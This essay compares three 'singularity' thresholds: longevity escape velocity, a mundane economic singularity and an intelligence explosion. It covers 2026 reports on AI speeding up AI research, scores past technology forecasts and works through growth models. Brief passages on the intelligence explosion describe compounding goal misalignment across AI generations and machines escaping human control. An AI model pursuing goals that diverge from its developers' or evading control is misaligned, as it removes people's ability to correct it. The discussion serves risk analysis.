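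Bottlenecks could also slow an intelligence explosion. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as it was, the whole process is only ten times as fast. Commenters reply that capable researchers find ways around bottlenecks. When data run short, for example, they can design algorithms that learn from less, or use computing power to generate more. One asks why bottlenecks didn't stop AlphaZero, a game-playing program, from far surpassing people at chess and Go. That reply works best where one resource can replace another. AlphaZero could practise by playing millions of games against itself inside a computer, but building a chip factory requires physical work. Still, even if bottlenecks limited AI research to ten times its current speed, that would be an enormous change.

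Physical limits will eventually stop any such process. Thorstad notes that the best chips have transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers accepts there is a ceiling but thinks it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had just reached it. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so at least human-level intelligence is possible on very little power. The limits Thorstad describes are serious for today's chips, but they don't imply a ceiling near human ability.

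His most interesting objection is that intelligence may grow far more slowly than computing power. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. Vinge (2005) had listed a similar possibility as one way a singularity might fail to happen, with the effectiveness of software rising only with the logarithm of the hardware's power.

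But much depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. A lead of 400 points in chess rating means odds of about ten to one, so if a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Chalmers warned that for any measure of intelligence on which the argument works, there is another, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. The useful measurement would be how much faster AI research goes when better models take part. Nobody could measure that in 2010, but by 2026 people had begun to.

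### How far the loop had gone by late 2026

By August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). That share doesn't measure how fast research is going, because coding is only part of research and the other parts can hold it back.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the speed itself. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that the company's combined benchmark score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that the cause was not faster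 growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. It thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, mainly by assisting researchers.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough figure of 80 percent for AI's contribution. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the rise in pace from 1 to 1.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7. That agrees fairly well with Anthropic's view in August, reported by Benzinga, that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

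Other measures give higher numbers. In informal polls, Anthropic staff using the newest internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's speed isn't the company's. In an earlier note, METR (2026) used the amount of code merged instead. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. If the new code was as good as the old, standard economic models imply that each researcher's output at least doubled. In the simplest such model, with coding as half the job, output grows by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

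METR's estimate has weaknesses too. Its index covers well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. The years before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look better. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of model can produce a burst of progress that doesn't repeat.

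A single doubling of pace can't show that the loop is explosive. In the growth equation from the start, it could mean that c has jumped once and progress will continue at a new steady rate. It could also mean that p has risen above 1 and the rate will keep climbing. To tell these apart, researchers would need to see the better models cause another speed-up, and then another. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it wasn't confident and its view of the obstacles had changed several times.

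METR's finding about training compute weakens Thorstad's hardware objection, because it implies that progress can speed up without faster growth in training compute. It also matters for the loop, because software researchers can improve an algorithm without waiting for a new factory. But they need computers to test their ideas, so a loop that produced only ideas could still run short of computers. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which AI improves itself without human help and only computing power limits the pace.

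People are still needed at several points in the loop. They direct the research, and Claude mostly assists them. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish endorsed many of METR's conclusions, including that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". Choosing what to work on may be harder to hand over than writing code, but Claude is improving at that too. In a test described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude was given difficult points in real research projects and matched a human researcher's judgement about the next step 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

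Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's figures and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Those dates could be too early if people hand over the hardest tasks last. But AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. In May, METR criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking this possibility, and events later in the year supported the criticism.

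### Does it count without superhuman minds?

None of this would yet count as the Singularity for Vinge (1993), who wrote in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he wrote, the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

His reason was that superhuman minds would make the future unknowable. Animals adapt to most problems no faster than natural selection allows, while people can test ideas in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected that minds able to run such tests at far higher speeds would surpass people by about as much as people surpass other animals. He thought the deepest change would require more than speed, because a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years would probably never have a human insight. He said science fiction writers had noticed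 the problem early, when their most careful extrapolations ran into "an opaque wall across the future".

In his 2005 talk, Vinge said more mildly that what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable" than what came before. This claim is easier to defend, since people can sometimes foresee an outcome without foreseeing the steps, as with Deep Blue's victories. Vinge also distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years and would let people adjust their plans, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and, like an earthquake, give no obvious warning.

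Whether great change without superhuman minds counts as a singularity is partly a matter of definition, but Vinge also made a factual prediction. If machine minds proved impossible or far more difficult than expected, he thought hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design work that further progress required. The world would enjoy a golden age that was also "an end of progress". Wang's argument requires ordinary technologies to keep improving for decades under human designers. The history of chips supports Wang. The largest processors of the early 2000s had a few hundred million transistors, and by 2022 the figure was 114 billion. Engineers had automated much of the design work with ordinary software, long before any machine could match them at engineering in general.

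### The three thresholds compared

Escape velocity appears in this table in its exact form, longevity escape velocity.

| | Longevity escape velocity | Mundane singularity | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is crossed | The yearly fall in death rates overtakes their rise with age | World output passes a level that someone has chosen | AI can build better AI without human help |
| What drives it | Repair of the damage of ageing | Many ordinary technologies, better policy and catching up | AI research done by AI |
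| Is superhuman AI needed? | No, though it might help | No, by definition | Not to start the loop, but the loop produces it |
| Must the pace keep rising? | No, and the required pace may fall | No, a few decades of fast growth are enough | Gains must not shrink too quickly |
| How it could stall | New kinds of damage appear faster, or research stops | Poor countries catch up, or rules prevent building | Gains shrink, a slow step holds back the rest, or people stop it |
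| How predictable life remains | Fairly predictable from year to year | Fairly predictable, apart from which technologies succeed | Much less predictable once machines far surpass people |
| What people could prepare | Pensions, clinical trials, access to treatment | Power grids, planning rules, training | Outside testing, ways to pause, control over what AI aims for |

The thresholds differ most in what happens after they are crossed. If de Grey is right about the Methuselarity, medical progress can slow once it is far enough ahead of aging. A mundane singularity can end in ordinary growth at a much higher level of income. An intelligence explosion need not accelerate forever either, because Chalmers's argument requires only that machines reach AI++, or intelligence far above the human level. Self-improvement could run for five years and stop at a physical limit, and people would still share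 the world with those machines.

Stalling before that point would also do more harm in some cases than in others. If growth returned to normal halfway to one of Wang's levels, people would keep the reactors and robots they already had. If research on ageing stopped, patients who depended on the next treatment would eventually die without it. A stalled intelligence explosion might be the safest of the three, since it would give people time to understand the machines they had, but whether they could use that time would depend on how capable the machines already were.

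How people can prepare for each threshold depends partly on how predictable it is. Actuaries could track the approach to longevity escape velocity in national death rates, and governments would then have decades to change their pension systems before anyone reached 150. People could start preparing for a mundane singularity by approving power lines and training electricians, which would be useful even if growth were slower than expected. Most of the preparation for an intelligence explosion has to happen before it begins. The Decoder reports Anthropic's concern that rare cases in which an AI's goals differ from its developers' could multiply as each generation of AI built the next, until people lost control.

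Vinge and Chalmers disagree about whether people could decide not to go ahead. Vinge thought the competitive advantage of each step was so great that a ban would only ensure that somebody else took the step first. Chalmers thought a deliberate stop was possible but doubted that it could last indefinitely. Events in 2026 gave each of them some support. Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in September, and The Indian Express reports that its rivals OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the call, while Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump opposed it. But Anthropic was advancing at about twice its earlier rate during the same months, as Vinge would have expected.

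Vinge suggested favouring a soft takeoff. He recommended research that used computers to make people more capable, because researchers with such tools might keep up as the change approached. AI assistants have done some of this by helping people check code and read research. But METR also gives them as the main reason for the acceleration, which makes it harder for people to keep up.

### One without another

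Any of the three could happen alone. Suppose doctors learned to repair ageing damage well enough to reach longevity escape velocity while the economy grew by 3 percent a year and AI stayed roughly as it is. Death rates would fall dramatically, but the change would barely be visible in GDP. A mundane singularity could likewise happen without extending the maximum human lifespan. The boom between 1950 and 1977 came close to Wang's lowest level with no superhuman AI and no treatment for ageing.

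An intelligence explosion without the other two is harder to imagine but still possible. Given Chalmers's point about correlated abilities, machines might become vastly better at programming and mathematics but remain only a modest help in hospitals and on building sites. Regulators might also keep the new systems inside laboratories. In either case, the loop could run to completion in data centres long before it affected death rates or world output.

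A commenter on Harris's summary proposed defining the singularity by growth instead, as a more than tenfold increase in the economy within a decade. That is about 26 percent a year, well over twice the rate of Wang's level 3. This definition doesn't require any machine to surpass people, so a world with enough robots of ordinary human ability could meet it without meeting Vinge's.

The thresholds could also trigger one another. The most direct route is from a mundane singularity to an intelligence explosion. Cheap energy, better chips and robots that build data centres would provide more of the computing power that AI research needs, and all of them are on Wang's list or close to it. Greater wealth would also pay for more research of every kind. Wang's original argument left out an intelligence explosion, but the technologies he included could make one more likely.

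An intelligence explosion could bring about the other two by supplying researchers. Millions of copies of a machine that matched the best biologists could work on every kind of ageing damage at once. Such machines could also design the reactors and factories that Wang's targets require. New treatments would still need long clinical trials. Longer lives might in turn help research, since scientists with healthy careers of a century or more might make some progress that shorter careers would not allow.

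An intelligence explosion is also the threshold most likely to prevent the other two. Longevity escape velocity needs hospitals, laboratories and decades of peace, and a mundane singularity needs an economy that people still run for their own benefit. Machines outside human control could end all of these, which is why Good's condition that the first ultraintelligent machine be docile is so important.

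## How the mundane forecasts made since 2008 have turned out

Brian Wang's growth levels extend decades into the future, but many of the forecasts behind them are already due. Since 2008 his blog has carried predictions about nearly everything on his list, often with a price or a year. Some were his own, and he relayed others from companies and laboratories, which had reason to be optimistic because they were looking for customers, investors or grants.

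### The scorecard

A forecast counts as met if what it predicted arrived in the form described by the last year of the stated range. It is late if the prediction came true after that year, and failed if the year has passed and the prediction still hasn't come true. It is open if there is still time or if the target has no year. A prototype doesn't count as a product. Forecasts with two reasonable readings get two marks.

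| Forecast | Where things stand | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries near $60 per kilowatt-hour | In 2026, the cheapest common cells cost $58 and the average pack $117 | Met for cells, open for packs |
| Self-driving cars mainstream by 2016–2025 | Waymo drives about one American mile in 16,000; 63 percent of new Chinese cars had driver assistance in 2025 | Failed for driverless cars, met for driver assistance in China |
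| Small factory-built reactors from 2013–2018 | A few small plants, none from a production line | Failed |
| Fusion net gain by 2013 | First achieved in December 2022 | Late |
| Shape-changing "3-D fax" devices by 2012 | No product | Failed |
| DNA robots in human patients by 2019 | Tests in animals only by the deadline | Failed |
| A 17-exaflop optical computer by 2020 | No such machine; the fastest electronic supercomputer reached 1.8 exaflops in 2025 | Failed |
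| HP's memristor machine by 2019 | A 2017 prototype with ordinary memory | Failed |
| Cheap access to orbit | About $2,700 a kilogram, down from $18,500 | Met for cargo, open for passengers |
| 10–20 added years of life | World life expectancy is up about 4 years since 2008 | Open |
| Extreme poverty ended by 2030 | 808 million people in 2025, 9.9 percent of the world | Open, but far off course |

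Seven of these deadlines have passed. Fusion came nine years late, self-driving came on time if driver assistance counts, and the other five forecasts failed. That is a bad record, though the sample is small and not random. The record also favours vague targets. The battery and rocket forecasts do well partly because they gave a target price but no year, so they can't be late.

### Cheap cells, dearer batteries

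Some battery cells have reached $60 a kilowatt-hour, but packs still cost more on average. A cell is the sealed unit that stores energy, and a pack is many cells with a casing, cooling and electronics. Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) reports the yearly survey by the research firm BloombergNEF. Cells that use lithium iron phosphate, the cheapest common chemistry, cost $58 a kilowatt-hour, and packs of them cost $88. The average for all packs was $117. BloombergNEF (2025) had already found a few buyers paying as little as $50 for packs and $36 for cells.

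The long decline in battery prices is one of the clearest successes on Wang's list. Our World in Data reports that the price of lithium-ion cells fell from $7,500 per kilowatt-hour in 1991 to $181 in 2018, halving in the last four of those years. The average pack price reached a record low of $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, 8 percent below the year before, according to BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025).

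BloombergNEF expected the average pack price to fall again in 2026, but it rose by 5 percent, only the second increase since the survey began in 2010. The two averages imply a rise of 8 percent, and the difference is probably due to inflation. Demand for grid storage was stronger than expected, materials cost more, China changed its battery taxes and the United States imposed tariffs. In *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* (Kothari, 2026), Evelina Stoikou, who leads BloombergNEF's battery research, says such shocks typically don't alter the trend over five or ten years. If prices resumed the 8 percent yearly fall of 2025, the average pack would reach $60 in about 2034, but that is probably too early because Stoikou expects slower declines than before.

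Policy can offset years of falling battery prices. A pack costs $145 a kilowatt-hour in North America and $88 in China, mainly because of tariffs and the expense of building factories at home. At the 2025 rate of decline, closing that gap would take six years. Cheaper cells also have a limited effect on the price of the finished product. Joule Post puts the price of Tesla's Megapack 3, a large battery for power grids, at about $278 a kilowatt-hour before installation, while the average rack of storage batteries costs $89. The rest pays for power electronics, cooling and software, so even free batteries would cut the price by only about a third.

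### Driverless, but rare

One kind of self-driving has become "mainstream" in China, where many new cars can steer and control their speed while the driver watches the road. People's Daily Online's *Shift in intelligent EVs enthuses consumers* reports that 62.58 percent of new passenger cars had such a system between January and July 2025. Global Times' *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that the share reached 70 percent in 2026, and that more than 30 percent of new models could also follow a navigation route. Huawei, which supplies these systems, planned to offer city navigation in cars costing about $21,500, half what cars with this feature had previously cost.

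But a driver who has to watch the road can't sleep, work or stay at home while the car makes a delivery. Those gains require driverless cars, which remain rare. Waymo, the largest American operator, reports that it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from 220.6 million three months earlier, a pace of about 200 million miles a year. Americans drove 3,323.8 billion miles in 2025, according to the federal highway agency's *Traffic Volume Trends*, so Waymo's current pace is about 0.006 percent of that total.

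The technology itself works well. Waymo calculates that over those 271 million miles its cars had about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, 95 percent fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had on the same kinds of streets. For crashes causing any injury, it calculates a reduction of 82 percent. These are the company's own estimates, but they rely on crash reports that it must file with the government and that other researchers can examine. Its most debatable choice is to raise the human injury rate to allow for crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in crashes causing any injury would still be about 74 percent.

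The forecast failed on scale, and how late driverless cars will be depends on which growth rate continues. Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 by early 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. If its mileage grew tenfold every two years, it would reach 6 percent of American driving in about 2032. In California, however, growth has slowed. Driverless rides there were 50 percent higher in September 2026 than a year earlier, but Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that the weekly rate was only about 8 percent above its April peak. If mileage grew 50 percent a year, Waymo would reach 6 percent in the early 2040s.

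Hubbard also found that Waymo's cars drove 47.9 percent of their California miles without a passenger in the third quarter, up from 41.1 percent in the second. The data don't show why the share rose, but the fleet may have grown faster than demand. Waymo's staff still helped cars remotely about four times per hundred rides, and that work grew with the total miles driven, including the empty ones. The finance chief of Lyft, which maintains Waymo cars in Nashville, told Sriram in *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end* that robotaxis would take "a long time" to reach a meaningful scale.

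### Reactors without a factory

Small reactors were supposed to avoid the delays of ordinary nuclear plants because a factory would make them in series and deliver them by truck or ship, so builders would not have to assemble each one on site. Hyperion Power Generation, an American start-up, hoped to deliver the first of its small sealed reactors in 2013 but never built one. NuScale, a better-funded rival, won the first American certification for a small modular design in January 2023. That November, NuScale and its customers cancelled their first plant, in Idaho, after the expected price of its power rose from $58 to $89 a megawatt-hour.

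Russia and China built small reactors. A Russian barge with two of them began supplying power to an Arctic town in late 2019, and a gas-cooled plant in eastern China entered commercial operation in December 2023, eleven years after construction began. Both started operating later than Wang forecast, and neither came from the kind of production line that was central to the idea.

Solar power, which needed no new physics, has supplied the cheap electricity that the small reactors were meant to provide. The usual measure is the levelised cost, the average price at which a plant must sell electricity to cover its lifetime costs. pv magazine's *Solar LCOE to fall 30% by 2035, says BloombergNEF* (2026) gives $39 a megawatt-hour for a typical solar farm in 2025, down from a little over $60 at the start of the decade. Projects that combined solar panels with batteries averaged $57. Both figures are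 well below NuScale's $89, although the comparison is a little unfair because a reactor can keep running through a dark winter week, unlike a battery that lasts a few hours.

Fusion did need a scientific advance, which came on 5 December 2022, when the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel capsule and the capsule released 3.15 megajoules. By April 2025 the laboratory had raised the output to 8.6 megajoules. Physicists call this net gain because the fuel releases more energy than the laser light delivers, but the lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot. If the 2013 forecast meant getting more electricity out than in, it failed.

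### Devices that stayed in the laboratory

The forecasts that did worst gave dates for devices that had no working commercial version at the time. One such device was the "3-D fax", a proposed mass of tiny machines that would work together to take on the shape of a distant object. Carnegie Mellon University and Intel built some simple modules in the 2000s, but the modules were too large and too few to copy anything useful.

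DNA robots got further. These are folded strands of DNA that open and release a drug when they meet a particular molecule. Ido Bachelet's group in Israel had them working in live cockroaches by 2014, and in 2018 another team used them in mice to block the blood supply of tumours. Treating people would have required safety trials, a way to manufacture the strands in quantity and evidence that they worked better than existing drugs, and five years was never likely to be enough.

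The computing forecasts failed differently, because the world got much of the benefit without the predicted machines. Optalysys, a British company that planned to calculate with beams of light, projected a system equivalent to 17 exaflops, or 17 billion billion operations a second, by 2020. It didn't build one, and later turned to chips for encrypted data. El Capitan, the fastest supercomputer on the standard ranking in November 2025, reached 1.8 exaflops in high-precision arithmetic. But AI uses lower-precision arithmetic, in which about 17,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2022 can do 17 exaflops, and AI companies run clusters several times that size.

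HP's machine was to use memristors, components whose electrical resistance depends on the current that has previously passed through them. They would have replaced both a computer's fast working memory and its slower storage. The prototype that HP's successor showed in 2017 had 160 terabytes of memory, but all of it was conventional. Computing power has grown greatly since 2014, but neither of these approaches produced that growth.

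### Orbit, lifespans and poverty

Harry Jones, an engineer at NASA, calculated in 2018 that putting a kilogram into low orbit had cost about $18,500 on average between 1970 and 2000. SpaceX's Falcon 9 brought that down to about $2,700. The company lands and reuses the first stage, and it flew the rocket more than 160 times in 2025. This has greatly helped satellite owners, but a passenger seat still costs tens of millions of dollars, so the "open access to space" on Wang's list of benefits is a long way off.

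Ordinary lifespans have risen by about four years since 2008, and nobody has yet extended them by a decade. Most of the gain came from poorer countries catching up, and little of it came from the treatments Wang had in mind.

Unlike the other forecasts, the one for poverty depends more on growth and peace in poor countries than on any invention. The World Bank's 2025 estimate is that 808 million people live on less than $3 a day at 2021 prices. For all of them to rise above that line by 2030, about 160 million would have to do so each year, nearly four times the average pace since 1990. Much of the earlier progress took place in China, where hardly anyone is still below the line.

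### Did mass production make the difference?

The results suggest a pattern in which factory goods did best while large construction, regulated products and biology lagged. There is a plausible mechanism. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of an aeroplane fell by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. If L is that percentage, written as a fraction, then after d doublings

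cost = starting cost × (1 − L)^d

Suppose L is 0.2 for every product, so that each doubling of total output cuts the cost by 20 percent. A manufacturer of small products whose total output doubles ten times cuts the cost by 89 percent. A reactor company that goes from four plants to eight has doubled its total output only once, so it cuts the cost by 20 percent. Engineers who make small products get far more experience, even if those in both industries learn from it equally well.

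Battery and solar prices fit this mechanism well, and so does the failure of the small reactors, which never reached the production volume that was supposed to make them cheap. The Falcon 9 also supports the mechanism more than it contradicts it. Although rockets are large, dangerous and heavily regulated, flying the same booster repeatedly gives its engineers practice much as a production line does.

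Other cases don't fit this pattern. Electronics are the best example of mass production, yet the optical computer and the memristor machine both failed. Fusion gain came from a single building that cost about $3.5 billion. Biology can also move fast, as the covid vaccines did in 2020, when governments paid for manufacturing before the trials had finished.

Making something in a factory doesn't guarantee that it gets cheaper either, because prices rise when buyers want more than factories can make, however much engineers have learned about making it. Gas turbines are made in factories, yet the cost of American gas plants has reached record highs because data centres need so much power, according to Semafor's *Battery storage prices drop to record low, report finds* (2026). BloombergNEF's *Battery Storage Costs Hit Record Lows* (2026) reports that solar and wind power also became more expensive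 in 2025.

The forecasts that did well were about things people could already buy, a simpler rule that fits the eleven cases better. In 2008 customers could buy lithium-ion batteries and launches to orbit, so the forecaster only had to expect more of them at lower prices. Nobody was selling a 3-D fax, a DNA robot or a memristor computer. Forecasters cannot apply Wright's formula until somebody sells the first unit, and nobody knows how to predict when that will be.

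This rule was made with hindsight, and eleven cases can't prove it. A fairer test would be a product that has only just reached the market. Sodium-ion cells, which need no lithium, entered BloombergNEF's survey in 2026 at $80 a kilowatt-hour in China, well above the $58 for established lithium cells. If the rule is right, their price should fall quickly as production grows, while the first series of small reactors falls further behind schedule.

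### The technology left off the list

Wang left superhuman AI off his list of 18 technologies, but AI has since advanced further than most of them. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Alpöge, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, says he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

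The sceptics Wang was answering, and many people who took AGI seriously, got the order of difficulty between two technologies nearly backwards. In 2008 a small reactor on the back of a truck would have seemed a much safer prediction than a machine that could settle the most famous problem in mathematics, because engineers had been building compact reactors for submarines since the 1950s.

In *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, Kokotajlo (2020) started from the view, which he said almost everyone shared, that the world would probably be importantly different by the time advanced AGI arrived. He listed changes that might come first, including fusion power, asteroid mining, factories that build with molecules, drugs that improve thinking, powerful theorem provers and software that completes a programmer's code. He called the list a brainstorm and his probabilities hasty guesses, so it would be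 unfair to score it as a set of forecasts. Six years later, the entries that have come true are nearly all software. Programmers at the leading laboratories use AI to write most of their code, and theorem provers have become very powerful, but nobody mines asteroids or sells fusion power.

A developer can test a software change in minutes and distribute it to a million users the same day. NuScale's engineers, by contrast, waited years for regulatory approval and then lost their customers before they could learn anything from a finished plant.

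The proof is strong evidence of progress in AI but very weak evidence of progress towards abundance, since it did not make electricity cheaper or cure any disease. Wang's nine benefits were mostly physical, and work on those has produced some excellent products, such as cheap cells and reusable rockets, but nothing close to a singularity. The range of problems machines can think about has grown astonishingly since 2008, while improvements in the goods, transport and medical treatments available to people have been good by historical standards but well short of what Wang hoped for.

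### Is "mundane" still a clear line?

Wang's definition excludes superhuman AI but allows other AI. On that reading, driverless cars still qualify. Waymo's software is better than people at avoiding crashes, but it can only drive, which is far from being able to do everything a mind can. It was already normal in 2008 for a machine to beat people at one task, as Deep Blue had at chess.

Robots are harder to classify as mundane or not. The industrial robots of 2008 repeated movements that an engineer had programmed. In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics, a version of its general-purpose model Gemini that produces movements as well as text. The model that lets a robot fold a shirt it has never seen belongs to the same family as the models that write code and solve mathematical problems. If that family becomes superhuman, a robot that uses it will go beyond what Wang counts as mundane,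 even if the robot itself hasn't changed.

One possible test of whether a forecast is mundane is whether it could still come true if AI stopped improving tomorrow. Batteries and solar panels would keep getting cheaper, because manufacturers would still learn from making them. SpaceX would keep flying. Waymo could keep expanding with roughly the software it has, since its main difficulties are now cars, permits and customers. Robots that can do most household and factory work probably would not arrive, because today's models aren't good enough. By this test, much of Wang's list is still mundane, but robotics, the entry that could do most to raise growth in rich countries, no longer is. Each new generation of AI makes more things possible without further progress, so a robot that fails the test in 2026 may pass it in 2030.

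AI and the rest of the list also compete for the same resources. Data centres have pushed up the cost of gas plants, and they also buy the storage batteries whose price jumped by 23 percent in 2026. Cheap energy may give AI only limited help in return. Kokotajlo's impression in 2020 was that energy, raw materials and unskilled labour together made up less than half the cost of computing. If that is still true, making all three free would less than double the computing power a given budget buys.

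Public opinion also links robotaxis to the wider AI industry. When Lyft's finance chief explained why robotaxis would spread slowly, he cited hardware, regulation, operations and a backlash against AI over data centres and lost jobs. A city council that is angry about a data centre may hold that against a robotaxi company applying for a permit.

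## When research gains outrun diminishing returns

Better batteries make electric cars cheaper, but they don't produce more battery researchers. For progress to reach escape velocity by driving further progress, each advance has to lead to enough new research to overcome the greater difficulty of the next one. Growth economists model this with an equation in which the outcome depends on two numbers.

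### The research equation

g = dR^L / A^B

Here g is the yearly growth rate of technology, A is its level, R is research effort (roughly, the number of researchers), and d is a constant. L measures the gain from more effort. If L is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. L is lower if researchers get in each other's way. B measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If B is 1, the same researchers achieve half the percentage growth once technology has doubled.

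Suppose the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n. The top of the fraction then grows at the rate Ln and the bottom at Bg. Growth can hold steady only if the two match, so it settles at

g = Ln/B

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimated L/B at about a third for the American economy. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the main models, uses the same figure. Bloom et al. also found that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. Doubling every 13 years means growing by 5.3 percent a year, and a third of that is 1.8 percent, close to the 2 percent a year at which technology in rich countries has improved.

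This kind of growth depends on an ever larger research workforce. With L = 1 and B = 3, if the number of researchers stopped rising when growth was 2 percent a year, growth would fall to 1 percent in about 17 years and keep falling.

### When machines do the research

Now let machines do the research, and suppose society spends a fixed share of its output on them. When better technology doubles output, the research budget buys twice as many machines, so R rises in step with A. The equation becomes

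g = (constant) × A^(L − B)

If L is less than B, growth slows as technology improves. If they are equal, growth is steady, and if L is greater than B, growth speeds up without limit. These three cases correspond to the three curves of the growth equation introduced at the start, with p now equal to 1 + L − B.

Trammell and Korinek give one estimate on each side of this threshold. L/B is about 1/3 for the whole economy. It is about 5 for computer chips, because chip efficiency has grown five times as fast as the workforce that improves it. In the table, L is 1 in both cases and growth starts at 5 percent a year.

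| Year | Growth if L/B is 1/3 | Growth if L/B is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| 10 | 2.5 percent | 8.3 percent |
| 20 | 1.7 percent | 25 percent |
| 24 | 1.5 percent | 125 percent |
| 25 | 1.4 percent | infinite |

In the first case, technology takes 30 years to double and another 120 to double again. In the second, the first three doublings take about 11, 6 and 3.5 years. Real chips have improved much faster than 5 percent a year. If their efficiency were doubling every 18 months when machines took over the research, the same formula would give infinite efficiency in under three years. This impossible result shows that the formula leaves out a lot, including the factories that make the chips.

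Automated research could matter a great deal even below the threshold. If L/B is 1/3 and the population keeps growing at rate n, long-run growth rises from n/3 to n/2. There could also be a large temporary burst of growth. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. Spending on information-processing equipment is less than 2 percent of American GDP, so it could rise for a long time before the size of the economy limited it.

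So far, output has grown only because technology improved. But people also invest output in machinery, which produces more output. If a is the share of production that capital accounts for, capital eventually grows as A^(1/(1 − a)), and the condition for explosive growth becomes

L/B > 1 − a

Capital's share, a, is about a third today, so L/B would have to exceed two-thirds for growth to explode. But AI that did more of the work would raise a. Using Bloom's estimate of 0.32 for L/B, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) that growth explodes once a passes 0.68. Growth could therefore explode despite weak returns to research, but only if machines also took over much of the work outside the laboratory.

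Trammell and Korinek treat automating production as the surer route to faster growth. If machines can build more machines without human labour, the economy can grow as fast as they copy themselves, even without new discoveries. In their review, automating research alone could have little effect on long-run growth, or it could cause a more extreme growth explosion than automating production would.

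### Sectors that speed each other up

Measuring technology with a single number obscures the difference between chips and everything else. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which several research sectors help one another. Korinek, one of the four authors, did this research at the University of Virginia and now works at an institute run by Anthropic.

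The model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better AI software and better chips provide more AI workers, who do research on software, chips and other technology. In the economic loop, AI workers raise output, and people spend some of the added output on more computing and more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In money terms, this means every dollar spent on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

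In the model, whether an economy has crossed that line depends only on labour's share of income, the returns to research in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. The figures for returns come from Bloom's team and from research on how quickly AI algorithms improve.

A rough version of the calculation assumes that AI does a share f of the tasks in every sector, that labour earns two-thirds of income, and that the return to research is 5 for chips, 1 for software and 1/3 for the rest of the economy. If the number of AI workers rises by 1 percent, research effort rises by f percent in every sector. The extra AI labour directly raises output by 2f/3 percent, research adds another f/3, and investment in ordinary machinery brings the total to 1.5f percent.

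| What the extra AI workers bring about | Resulting rise in the AI workforce |
|---|---|
| Better chips | 5f percent |
| Better software | f percent |
| Higher output, which buys more chips | 1.5f percent |
| Total | 7.5f percent |

Once f passes about 13 percent, 7.5f is more than 1, and the original 1 percent grows with each round.

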